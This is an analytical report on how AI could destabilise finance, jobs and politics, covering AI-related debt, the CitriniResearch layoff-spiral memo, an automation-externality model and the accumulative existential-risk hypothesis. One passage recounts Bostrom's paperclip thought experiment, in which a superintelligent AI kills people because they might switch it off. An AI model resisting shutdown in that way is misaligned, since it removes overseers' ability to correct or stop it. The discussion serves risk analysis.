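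In *Ex Machina*, 30 copies of one model with identical instructions disagreed only when the right answer depended on guessing what others would do, and all made the same choice when one option was clearly better. This is evidence that copies of one model don't always act alike. The risk of herding is probably greatest when news looks unambiguous, as a convincing forgery would.

Nobody can yet say how close markets are to this situation. The FSB said in 2024 that data on how financial firms use AI was limited, and in 2026 Anand and colleagues still recommended that regulators start collecting information on which kinds of AI investors use.

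AI agents could also act for ordinary bank customers. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, Barr said that such agents could speed up bank runs and overwhelm the usual safeguards, even when acting with their owners' permission. An agent might check a bank's accounts every minute, far more often than its owner would.

### How the AI boom is financed

The other danger comes from the money behind AI. In February 2026 Federal Reserve staff were more worried about high technology share prices than about technology companies' debt (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*). By November their attention had shifted to the debt. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report* found that borrowing for data centres and other advanced computing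 had reached $680 billion by October. That was five times the 2023 total and nearly a third of all the highly rated debt that non-financial companies were issuing.

The seven largest AI companies were on course to owe more than $800 billion in ordinary debt by the end of the year. Their other commitments, such as leases, energy contracts and guarantees, could exceed $3 trillion. Barr described the $3 trillion figure as a maximum, and it includes payments due many years from now at their full value, so it is not an estimate of likely losses.

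A loss could spread through several companies and investors. Suppose a small cloud company buys AI chips with a loan from a private credit fund, which lends directly to businesses. The chips secure the loan, and a large technology company guarantees their resale value. The fund's money comes from pension funds and insurers, and perhaps partly from a bank. If the cloud company's customers then stop paying, it can't repay the loan, so the fund takes the chips and tries to sell them. Other lenders may be selling chips at the same time, which pushes the price down. The technology company must pay the difference between the sale price and the guaranteed value just when its own income from AI is falling. If the guarantee doesn't cover the whole loss, the fund and its investors bear the rest.

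Chips are also poor security for a long loan. A commentary in Capital Ethiopia (2026) says they make up about half the cost of a data centre and are effectively unusable after three to five years, unlike the railways and fibre-optic cables of earlier booms.

Chip makers and large cloud companies finance some of the demand for their own products. They have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and smaller cloud companies, which spend much of it on the investors' chips and computing services. Critics call this circular financing. Barr said the sums were small for the investors but critical for the recipients, which would eventually have to replace the money with income from customers.

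Guarantees and investments like these can absorb losses as well as spread them. The Federal Reserve's report noted that the largest companies might bear the losses and shield everyone else, but that their exposure could be much larger than their published debts suggest. Whether losses are absorbed or spread depends on their size, as in the bank networks modeled by Acemoglu and colleagues.

The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of AI exposure, according to Mint (2026). Their direct involvement is hard to judge from this figure because it includes electricity companies and the big technology firms, most of which could survive a sharp fall in AI spending. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) argues that insurers, pension funds and private credit funds would bear more of the losses than banks. That may protect depositors, but it would also make the losses harder for regulators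 to see.

Private credit funds could lose money whether AI disappoints or succeeds. Many of their loans are to software companies, which may lose business to AI. Partly for this reason, the share of respondents to the Federal Reserve's survey who cited private credit as a risk rose from 22% to 50% in the spring of 2026, according to PYMNTS.

A widely quoted figure from the same survey is that 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system in the autumn of 2026, up from 50% in the spring. According to the Federal Reserve, the share was 9% in the spring of 2025 and 30% that autumn. The latest survey had only 23 respondents, so 87% means 20 people. They named risks that worried them and did not estimate how likely those risks were. Some of them were also thinking of cyberattacks, which have nothing to do with debt.

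The Bank of England had reached a similar view in July. Milliken and Seers report that it warned about heavy borrowing by AI companies and about hedge funds that borrow to buy shares. But in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank also judged British banks strong enough to keep supporting households and businesses in a crisis.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Respondents answered the autumn survey in September and October, before the latest turmoil at the chip maker Nvidia, whose chief executive stepped down on 12 November, according to Schroeder. Markets also sold off that autumn.

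iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders became reluctant to lend more to AI projects and that companies shelved some planned bond sales. Barr said that borrowing costs had risen significantly in recent months for the weaker companies that depend most on outside money. Many loans fall due between 2027 and 2029, and the rating agency Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance them.

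The largest banks seemed better protected. In his November speech, Barr said he was "less concerned about direct losses" because the debt behind the boom was still limited, and he called those banks' capital a bulwark.

So far this looks like a cascade with a loop gain below one, but that says little about how a larger fall would end.

A financial crisis needs borrowers who can't repay, or institutions that have promised cash on demand and don't have it. A fall in share prices alone does not cause one. It makes shareholders poorer, but companies owe them no fixed sum that they could rush to withdraw. Between 2000 and 2002 the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value and many telecoms companies defaulted on their debts, yet the American recession was mild and there was no general run on the banks. In 2008 the losses fell on banks and funds that had borrowed heavily, and the damage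 was far greater.

The best reply to this argument is that investors also borrow to buy shares. Barr was more worried about hedge funds than about AI companies' lenders, because a sharp fall in prices could force the funds into what he called "self-reinforcing fire sales". A fund with $100 of its own money might borrow $200 to hold $300 of shares. If prices fall by 10%, its shares are worth $270, and only $70 of that is its own money. To get back to three dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, it must sell $60 of shares, a fifth of the original $300.

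Suppose such funds own a tenth of the market, and selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 2%. An initial fall of 10% makes the funds sell 2% of the market, which lowers prices by another 4%. The loop gain is therefore 0.4, and the total fall is about 17%. If the funds held six dollars of shares for each dollar of their own, the gain would be 1 and the selling would not die out by itself. These numbers are invented, but they show why borrowing by a few large investors can matter more than share prices.

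A slump could also do harm without a banking crisis. In a November speech, Federal Reserve governor Michelle Bowman warned that lower share prices could weaken consumer spending, as Mint reported in *Fed's Bowman Warns of Stock Correction If AI Bets Don't Pan Out*. If a recession followed, it would weaken borrowers with no connection to AI.

### Trading halts and other brakes

After the Flash Crash, the SEC introduced automatic trading halts for every share in the S&P 500. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange that had stopped trading for five seconds, wanted the same price limits and brief pauses in all the linked markets, so that selling could not move from a halted market to an open one. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, followed by an organised restart in which buyers and sellers submit their orders together. Anand and colleagues add that halts work whatever kind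 of AI is trading.

A trading halt helps when prices have fallen because buyers are briefly missing. It can't help much when the losses are real, because a pause doesn't make a data centre without customers more valuable. Halts also don't apply to private credit, where loans rarely change hands. If investors expect a long halt, they may hurry to sell before it begins. China introduced a rule for market-wide halts in January 2016, closed its market early twice within four days and then abandoned the rule.

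A kill switch cancels a single firm's orders and stops its trading programs. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. Kill switches are well suited to faults in one firm's software, such as the one that lost the American broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. They are much less suitable when many firms are in trouble together, because if every firm stops its programs at the same moment, the buyers disappear along with the sellers. This is roughly what happened to individual shares on 6 May 2010.

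Banks in Sheltered Harbor, an American scheme, prepare for cyberattacks by storing protected copies of customers' account records, so that people can access their money even if their own bank's systems are down. This protects against the loss of data at one bank but does not replace money that a bank has lost. It would also be less useful if the same attack, or the failure of a shared AI provider, disabled the systems needed to restore the accounts.

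## Job losses from AI and falling consumer spending

In February 2026, the investment research firm CitriniResearch (2026) published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a memo written as if looking back from June 2028. It describes a crisis that starts because AI works, whereas most worries about AI-related debt concern what happens if AI earns less than investors hope. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI, those workers spend less, and companies that lose sales replace more of their workers.

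### The spiral, link by link

The trouble begins in the software industry. By 2026, AI coding tools are so good that a company can credibly threaten to build its own version of a program it rents, which forces software firms to cut their prices. Software firms also lose sales when their customers lay off staff, because many charge for each employee who uses the program. A client that cuts 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. The software firms then lay off some of their own staff and spend the savings on AI.

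From early 2027, AI assistants do people's shopping. They check every delivery app, insurer and travel site for the lowest price, which eliminates the profits companies used to make from customers who didn't compare prices.

In the memo, people who lose good jobs take worse ones. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver, and new drivers like her push down pay for existing ones. Office workers who still have jobs save more in case they are next. CitriniResearch estimates that white-collar workers make up half of American employment but account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so it supposes that a 2% fall in white-collar jobs would cut that spending by 3% to 4%. In the memo's scenario, the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

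Software companies that private equity firms bought with borrowed money then start to default. The largest default is on a $5 billion loan to Zendesk, which makes customer service software. Many of these loans came from private credit funds, whose investors can't withdraw money at will. That should prevent a run, but much of the funds' money came from life insurers. When regulators require the insurers to hold more capital against the loans, the insurers have to raise money or sell assets while buyers are scarce, and the market crashes in November 2027.

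In the memo's scenario, the last link is the $13 trillion mortgage market. Borrowers who had excellent credit when they took out their loans have since lost the incomes that made the loans safe. By June 2028, house prices in San Francisco are 11% lower than a year earlier, unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. A full mortgage crisis has not yet begun. If it does, the memo's forecast is a fall in share prices comparable to the 57% drop of 2007 to 2009.

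CitriniResearch called all this "a scenario, not a prediction" and said that some of it would certainly not happen. Shares in software and payment companies fell anyway, and *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the memo had "spooked markets". That reaction is only weak evidence that the scenario is likely, because a trader who doubts a frightening story, like a depositor in Diamond's bank, may still sell because others might believe it.

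### Does the spiral have a brake?

CitriniResearch describes the spiral as a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake". Engineers would call it positive feedback, because each round adds to the next. Whether the spiral needs a brake to stop depends on the loop gain, which is the size of each round relative to the one before.

Suppose AI replaces 100,000 workers who earned $100,000 each, or $10 billion in total. New jobs and benefits replace a third of that income, and the workers cut their spending by $5 billion, three-quarters of the remaining loss. If every $100,000 of lost sales eliminates one more job, another 50,000 people are laid off, then 25,000, and so on. Total job losses approach 200,000, double the original number, and the spiral stops without any intervention.

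Even if none of the workers found another job or received any benefits, the gain would be only 0.75, and the total would approach 400,000. The spiral would run away only if something else raised the gain to one or more. In the memo, companies with falling sales automate faster to protect their profits. If they automated one extra job for every three they cut for lack of customers, the gain in this harsher case would be exactly one, and the layoffs would never die out.

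The scenario depends on companies automating more when sales fall, and there is little evidence that they do. A company that is short of customers has a reason to cut costs, but it also has less money for new systems and less work to automate. CitriniResearch argues that companies can pay for AI with the money they save on wages. Its example is a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI.

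The memo mostly leaves out what happens to the money the staff lose. In the same example, they lose $30 million, of which $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million stays with the company. The suppliers pay engineers, builders and electricity companies, and shareholders spend some of their profits. If the people who received the $10 billion in the first example spent an extra $2.5 billion of it on things that other people make, the second round of layoffs would be 25,000 instead of 50,000, and the total would be 150,000. The company might also cut its prices, leaving its customers more to spend elsewhere.

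Governments and central banks can lower the gain too. Unemployment benefits are especially useful because spending on them rises automatically as people lose their jobs. Lower interest rates encourage people to spend and invest, which protects jobs that would have been lost in later rounds. This helps even if CitriniResearch is right that cutting rates won't make a product manager worth $180,000 again when AI can do her work for $200 a month.

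A low loop gain is only partly reassuring, because AI keeps improving and each improvement can start new layoffs. If AI replaced another 100,000 people every month, a gain of one-half would eventually raise total monthly losses to 200,000, where they would level off. An unemployment rate of 10.2% would mean about 10 million more Americans out of work than in late 2026, and a long series of ordinary layoffs could produce that without any tipping point. That would be terrible, but a government could slow the losses at any stage, whereas a runaway spiral would get harder to stop with every round.

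### Why firms might automate too much

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) cite the memo and ask why sensible companies would still lay off workers if everyone can see that layoffs reduce demand.

In their model, *N* identical firms share a market equally. A worker costs *w* and an AI system that does the same job costs *c*, so each automated job saves *s* = *w* − *c*. A worker who loses a job replaces a share η of the lost income, and workers spend a share λ of their income on the firms' products. Each automated job therefore costs the whole market

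ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

in lost sales. The firm that automates the job bears only ℓ/*N* of this, and its rivals bear the rest. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, at a rate set by *k*. The most profitable share of jobs for a firm to automate is

(*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*,

while the share that would give all the firms together the highest profit is

(*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. (The formulas hold as long as both shares are between zero and one.)

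In the paper's main illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the market, and those who lose their jobs replace 30% of their lost income. At a wage of $100,000, each automated job saves the firm $70,000 and reduces sales across the market by $35,000. A firm with thousands of competitors loses almost none of that $35,000 itself, so it automates twice as much as would be best for the firms as a group. The table also assumes that the cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to $100,000 for the hardest.

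| Competing firms | Share of jobs automated | Extra profit per original job | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6,100 | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | $4,600 | 37% |
| 7 | 65% | $1,600 | 46% |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | 49% |

When there are very many firms, they gain nothing from automation because lost sales and installation costs cancel out their savings on wages. Their workers lose about half their income. Firms and workers would both be better off at 35% automation, the level a monopolist would choose because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself.

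The firms can't fix this by agreeing to automate less. Each firm's best choice in this model is the same whatever its rivals do, so each would gain by breaking the agreement. For the same reason, the model has only one equilibrium, whereas Diamond's bank could end up either calm or in a run. The model therefore shows excessive automation but doesn't produce a tipping point.

The model also lacks two links that Citrini's spiral needs. When spending falls, firms cut their prices and still sell everything they make, so nobody loses a job for lack of customers. Falling sales don't make firms automate more, either. In an extended version, where AI produces more than the worker it replaces, a fall in spending slightly weakens the incentive to automate, because there is less revenue to win from rivals. If AI were equally easy to fit into every job, firms could go from no automation to full automation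 once it became cheap enough. But this would be a common shock, because each firm would be responding to the price of AI and not to other firms' automation.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing each automated job by the amount of sales other firms lose because of it. In the example, the tax would be $30,000 with seven firms and almost $35,000 with very many. Retraining, severance pay and giving workers a share of profits would narrow the gap but not close it. A universal basic income would not change how much firms automate, because it adds the same amount to their sales whatever they choose. A tax on profits would not change it either.

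These results rank policies by how well they correct excessive automation, not by how well they stop a slump. A basic income would limit the fall in spending during a recession, which would save jobs. An automation tax also has practical problems. Officials would have to decide what counts as an automated job, and companies might move the work abroad.

The model covers one market in one period, with identical firms whose owners spend none of their profits there. Changing the last assumption affects the result only slightly. If the owners of seven firms spent half their profits in the market, the firms would automate 61% of jobs instead of 65%. What happens to workers who lose their jobs matters far more. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little instead of too much.

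The researchers think their simplifications mostly understate the problem. This is doubtful in one respect, because the model measures wages and profits in money and so leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. The researchers acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced enough workers for the effect to show up in the data. If it did, they would expect mass layoffs to coincide with falling profits, above all in industries with many small competitors.

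### Citadel Securities and other critics

Two days after the memo appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published a sarcastic rebuttal, arguing that people had confused how fast AI improves with how fast companies adopt it. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. Surveys showed little change in the share of people who used AI at work every day, and job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier.

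Citadel Securities also pointed out that the memo had missed how mass automation would raise the price of AI. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more chips and electricity, and the extra demand would push prices up. Companies would keep employing people wherever AI cost more. This should slow a sudden wave of automation, but probably only temporarily, since high prices also encourage companies to build more chip factories and design more efficient models.

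Another objection was to what the memo calls "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households. Citadel Securities answered that output and spending are equal by definition, so if output rises while consumers spend less, investment, government spending or net exports must be rising. This is correct, and it rules out a long boom in output that nobody buys, but a slump is still possible because the accounts also balance when output falls to match lower spending. In the memo, output does fall in 2027.

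Citadel Securities concluded that a lasting fall in demand would require much faster adoption of AI, the replacement of nearly all human labour, unlimited computing power, very little new investment and no response from governments. A severe recession would require much less. After the 2008 crisis, American unemployment reached 10% although employers had cut only about one job in sixteen. The argument is stronger against a permanent collapse in demand, because profits are eventually spent or invested and democratic governments rarely do nothing while millions of voters lose their jobs.

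Lichtenberg counts the economist Tyler Cowen and the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong among those who leaned towards Citadel's side. But Armstrong thought a more careful version of the scenario might hold up. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky wrote to him about the "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew but wages hardly rose. The economist Robert Allen, who coined the term, told Armstrong he thought Britain and the United States had been in another such pause since the early 1970s.

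A new Engels' pause, in which the economy grows for decades while most workers gain little, seems a more likely danger than a runaway spiral. Investment and spending by owners would sustain growth without a collapse in demand. Such a pause can still end in unrest, like the Swing riots of 1830, which took place during the original one.

### The figures to December 2026

Some of the memo's details about late 2026 can already be compared with events. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). Most of the other figures in the table come from Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026).

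| | Citrini's scenario for late 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | No sharp rise yet | 4.0% in November |
| Job postings | Falling sharply in software, finance and consulting | Total postings on the jobs site Indeed up 7.9% in a year |
| Pay after inflation | Falling for most of the year | Pay up 3.0% in the year to November, prices up 3.8% in the year to October |
| Interest rates | Long-term rates start to fall as investors expect weaker spending | Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate in December |

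Low unemployment is consistent with the scenario, because the memo also has it staying low in 2026. High earners in the memo live on their savings for a few months after losing their jobs, and new claims for unemployment benefit surge only in the third quarter of 2027. The fall in real pay fits the memo, but at least part of it has another explanation. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) mentions that the war in Iran had driven up petrol prices. High inflation and rising interest rates are the opposite of what a collapse in spending would normally produce.

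The job market weakened in the autumn. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and that the Labor Department lowered its figures for the previous two months by 78,000. Even so, employers added about 71,000 jobs a month over the year, compared with about 10,000 in 2025. A more worrying figure in Infokava is that 28% of unemployed people had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, the highest share outside a recession since 1950. The loop gain depends heavily on how quickly people find new work, so the share of long-term unemployed is a better warning sign than one bad month of hiring.

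Employers have attributed few layoffs to AI so far. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out companies that stop hiring instead of laying people off. Goldman's broader estimate, from June, was that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month.

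Monthly counts of job cuts blamed on AI vary too much to show a spiral. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 such cuts announced in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Employers blamed AI for about a fifth of all the cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2026. Cuts for all reasons in that period totaled 692,510, down 41% from the year before, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). More than half of the drop came from government employers, which had made huge cuts in 2025, while cuts at technology companies rose by 16%. The AI counts also depend on which reason companies choose to give. An executive may blame AI for layoffs that really followed poor sales, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

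An OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, published on 1 December, partly avoids this problem by comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of the firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, against 12% of the others, and that 39% of the AI users had added staff. If AI were already causing mass layoffs, the firms that use it should be cutting staff more often than the rest. These figures don't show that AI creates jobs, however, since growing firms may be more willing to try it. Some occupations have been hit much harder than average. Goldman Sachs found that employment in American call centres was 39% below its earlier trend.

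The clearest sign of harm is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

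Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these findings as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the gap. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would also have hurt young programmers. But the OECD survey is consistent with the payroll records. Among employers who said AI had played some part in their job cuts, 47% said inexperienced staff had suffered more, and 9% said experienced staff had.

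In Citrini's memo, spending also collapses because highly paid professionals lose their jobs, not young workers, and the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending. A 23-year-old who can't find a first programming job loses a great deal personally but was never paying a large mortgage. If the gap began to appear among workers in their forties, the danger to spending would be much greater.

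The AI boom has also created construction work. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres have grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022. Lichtenberg warns against subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this number. The layoff figure is a count of announcements and the construction figure is a statistical estimate, they cover different periods, and a construction job ends when the building is finished. Hindustan Times reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double that of a year earlier.

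This investment is one of the offsets that Citadel Securities expected, and so far it seems to be working. It is also the least dependable offset, because much of the money is borrowed. If lenders lost confidence in AI companies, building would slow and construction workers would lose their jobs, but companies that had already replaced office staff with AI would have little reason to rehire those staff.

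### From lost jobs to lost votes

In the memo, protesters block the entrances to Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks while politicians argue about who should pay for the crisis. Earlier waves of automation suggest that job losses can change votes long before they threaten a political system.

The economists Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in parts of the United States where industry had adopted more robots. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robot use had not grown in the years just before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost any factor that shifted a few votes could have changed the result. The study is therefore stronger evidence that robots affected the vote than that they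 decided the election.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They found that people more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after accounting for attitudes such as nativism. Thomas Kurer found in *The Declining Middle* (2020) that this support came mainly from people who still had routine jobs and felt their status slipping, and less from those who had lost such jobs. If that holds for AI, it could affect politics well before it affects employment. According to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026), 16% of workers in the OECD survey were very or extremely worried about losing their job to AI within a year, and another 40% were at least somewhat concerned.

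Rising unemployment doesn't determine whom workers will blame. If AI takes their jobs, AI companies are an obvious target, but so are foreigners, universities and whichever party is in power. In experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation threatened jobs. They believed her, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade hardly changed. In Danatbank's cities, the extra Nazi vote seems to have depended less on lost income than on whom the Nazis blamed.

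The studies of robots may also be a poor guide to AI because AI threatens different workers. Industrial robots mostly replaced factory workers in towns with few other employers, while the people now most exposed to AI are office workers, often young, educated and living in large cities. They have different politics and more alternatives, as labourers near manufacturing towns did in 1830. But educated people with no prospects can still organise effectively, as the young protesters in Nepal did.

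A shift in votes is also far from political breakdown, and it can lower the loop gain if voters who fear for their jobs elect a government that raises benefits or pays for retraining. The danger is greater if the government cuts spending as incomes fall, as Brüning did, because that would deepen the slump and give voters a reason to turn to parties that want to abolish elections. The memo hints at a similar problem, because American federal revenue comes mostly from taxes on people's pay and would shrink just as more people needed help. A government that can borrow in its own currency has time to find other taxes, but its politicians would have to agree on them.

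## The hypothesis that many small AI harms add up to collapse

Countries have recovered from mass layoffs, market crashes and political unrest. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that if AI caused many such harms over the same years, each arriving before societies had recovered from the last, they could add up to an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a decline from which humanity can never recover.

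### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which an extremely powerful AI system causes a sudden, worldwide disaster. In the best-known example, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material.

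Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI disruptions build up over time and wear down a society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. This could happen without superintelligence. Kasirzadeh compares it to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas has almost no effect but the total matters.

The distinction matters for a long-running dispute among AI researchers. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, he said the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were. If Kasirzadeh is right, the two sets of concerns overlap, because misinformation, surveillance and job losses could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe.

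### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, fake videos and propaganda tailored to each reader have made rational public debate nearly impossible by 2040. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, no government has managed to fund an adequate basic income, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.

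Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust one another or the authorities, which makes order harder to restore. AI systems make more mistakes in the chaos, including in hospitals and communication networks. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together.

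The scenario doesn't illustrate the hypothesis very well. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that is already fragile, but the scenario's trigger is an attack that blacks out three continents. That would be a disaster even for healthy societies, so the years of earlier damage may add little to the outcome. A better illustration would use a trigger that countries have survived before, such as a blackout the size of the 2025 one in Spain and Portugal, and show why the earlier damage made it cause a collapse.

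### When damage outruns repair

Harms don't pile up indefinitely if societies repair them. Suppose a society carries *D* units of unrepaired damage and each year repairs

0.2*D*(1 − *D*/200).

When damage is low, the society repairs about a fifth of it each year. As damage grows, it also affects the courts, engineers and public budgets that repair depends on, and repair stops at 200 units. Damage settles at the level where yearly repair equals the new damage AI causes each year.

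| New damage per year | Level at which damage settles | Sudden extra damage needed to tip the society |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 141 |
| 8 | 55 | 89 |
| 9 | 68 | 63 |
| 11 | Never settles | None |

An increase from 5 to 9 units a year more than halves the shock that the society can survive, even though damage still settles. Above 10 units a year, damage exceeds the most that the society can repair, and the society collapses without any trigger.

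The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that small harms produce a tipping point only if they weaken the society's capacity for repair. If the society could repair a fifth of its damage every year, however much there was, then with 9 new units a year the damage would settle at 45 units, and the society would eventually recover from any shock.

Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate the critical thresholds, but she suggests that researchers could do so from past trends, expert judgement and continuous monitoring. Until they do, they can't use the hypothesis to tell a society that is close to collapse from one that has a lot of damage but is in no danger of collapsing.

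### Five claims in a chain

The argument for accumulative existential risk needs five claims:

1. AI causes repeated local harms.
2. The harms accumulate faster than societies repair them.
3. They weaken several systems at once, such as the economy, politics and defence.
4. These systems are linked, so that failure in one spreads to the others.
5. The resulting collapse is irreversible.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that every step from a local failure to a permanent loss needs its own argument, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the next. Even a chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have a 33% chance of being true together. At 50% each, the chance would be 3%. Nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities,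 and the paper offers none.

### Do the harms build up?

The hypothesis's best-supported claim is that AI causes repeated local harms. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that a separate OECD count reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026.

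These counts are a poor measure of how dangerous AI is becoming. Help Net Security links the increase to wider use of AI, so harm per use may not have risen. The OECD has recently recorded about as many incidents in a month as the database records in a year, so the totals depend heavily on what each project counts. A minor error and a death can also each count as one incident. The counts still support the claim at issue, which is only that local harms keep happening.

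It is much harder to show that harms accumulate faster than societies repair them, because the databases record new harms but not how many old ones remain. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why some might go unrepaired. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic reply is acceptable, but over months the replies may make it harder for the person to consider any other explanation. None of the replies would appear in an incident database. If the person becomes isolated, it is also hard to tell whether the assistant caused this or they turned to it because they were already lonely.

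People can't repair harm they haven't noticed, so damage could plausibly build up this way. But Li and colleagues stress that repeated use is not harmful in itself. They cite research in which people felt less lonely after using AI companions, and a study of teenagers in which social media use was associated with better moods for some and worse for others.

There is some historical evidence that societies weaken before they fall. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses yearly records of building activity and climate in the south-western United States over eight centuries. The records cover five major transformations, and the researchers found that a loss of resilience systematically preceded collapse. This supports the idea of gradual erosion, but it doesn't show that accumulated small harms caused it.

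Other evidence suggests the opposite. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) found that frequent disturbances made past human populations more resilient. A society that suffers many small shocks may learn to cope with them, just as a bank may improve its defences after several minor cyberattacks. If AI harms work like this, a steady stream of them could make collapse less likely.

Both results could apply to AI. People probably learn most from harms they can see and trace to a cause, such as a crash or a fraud, and much less from the slow changes that Li and colleagues describe. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for hidden harms than for the kind that incident databases mostly record.

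### Does failure spread?

AI could weaken several systems at once because companies, governments and armies all use it, sometimes relying on the same few models. A flaw in a widely used model could affect all of them, much as one faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted both airlines and hospitals. In experiments, whole groups of AI agents have changed their behaviour together, which suggests another way many systems could go wrong at the same time.

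But AI can also strengthen the systems it might damage. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it helps operators of essential services to detect faults and helps defenders to find weaknesses in their networks. The hypothesis requires the harm to outweigh the help in several systems at once, and no study has shown this for a whole society. The damage is also unlikely to be the same everywhere. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects the European Union's worker protections and the Chinese government's tight control over AI to produce different results from the American approach. A country that escapes the worst could help others to recover.

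Kasirzadeh supports the claim that failure spreads between systems by citing a model by Buldyrev and colleagues, in which two networks that depend on each other collapse suddenly. Texas in 2021 is a smaller, real example, since power cuts stopped some of the gas supply that power stations needed. The supposed spiral of layoffs and falling spending would be another link, from companies to households and back.

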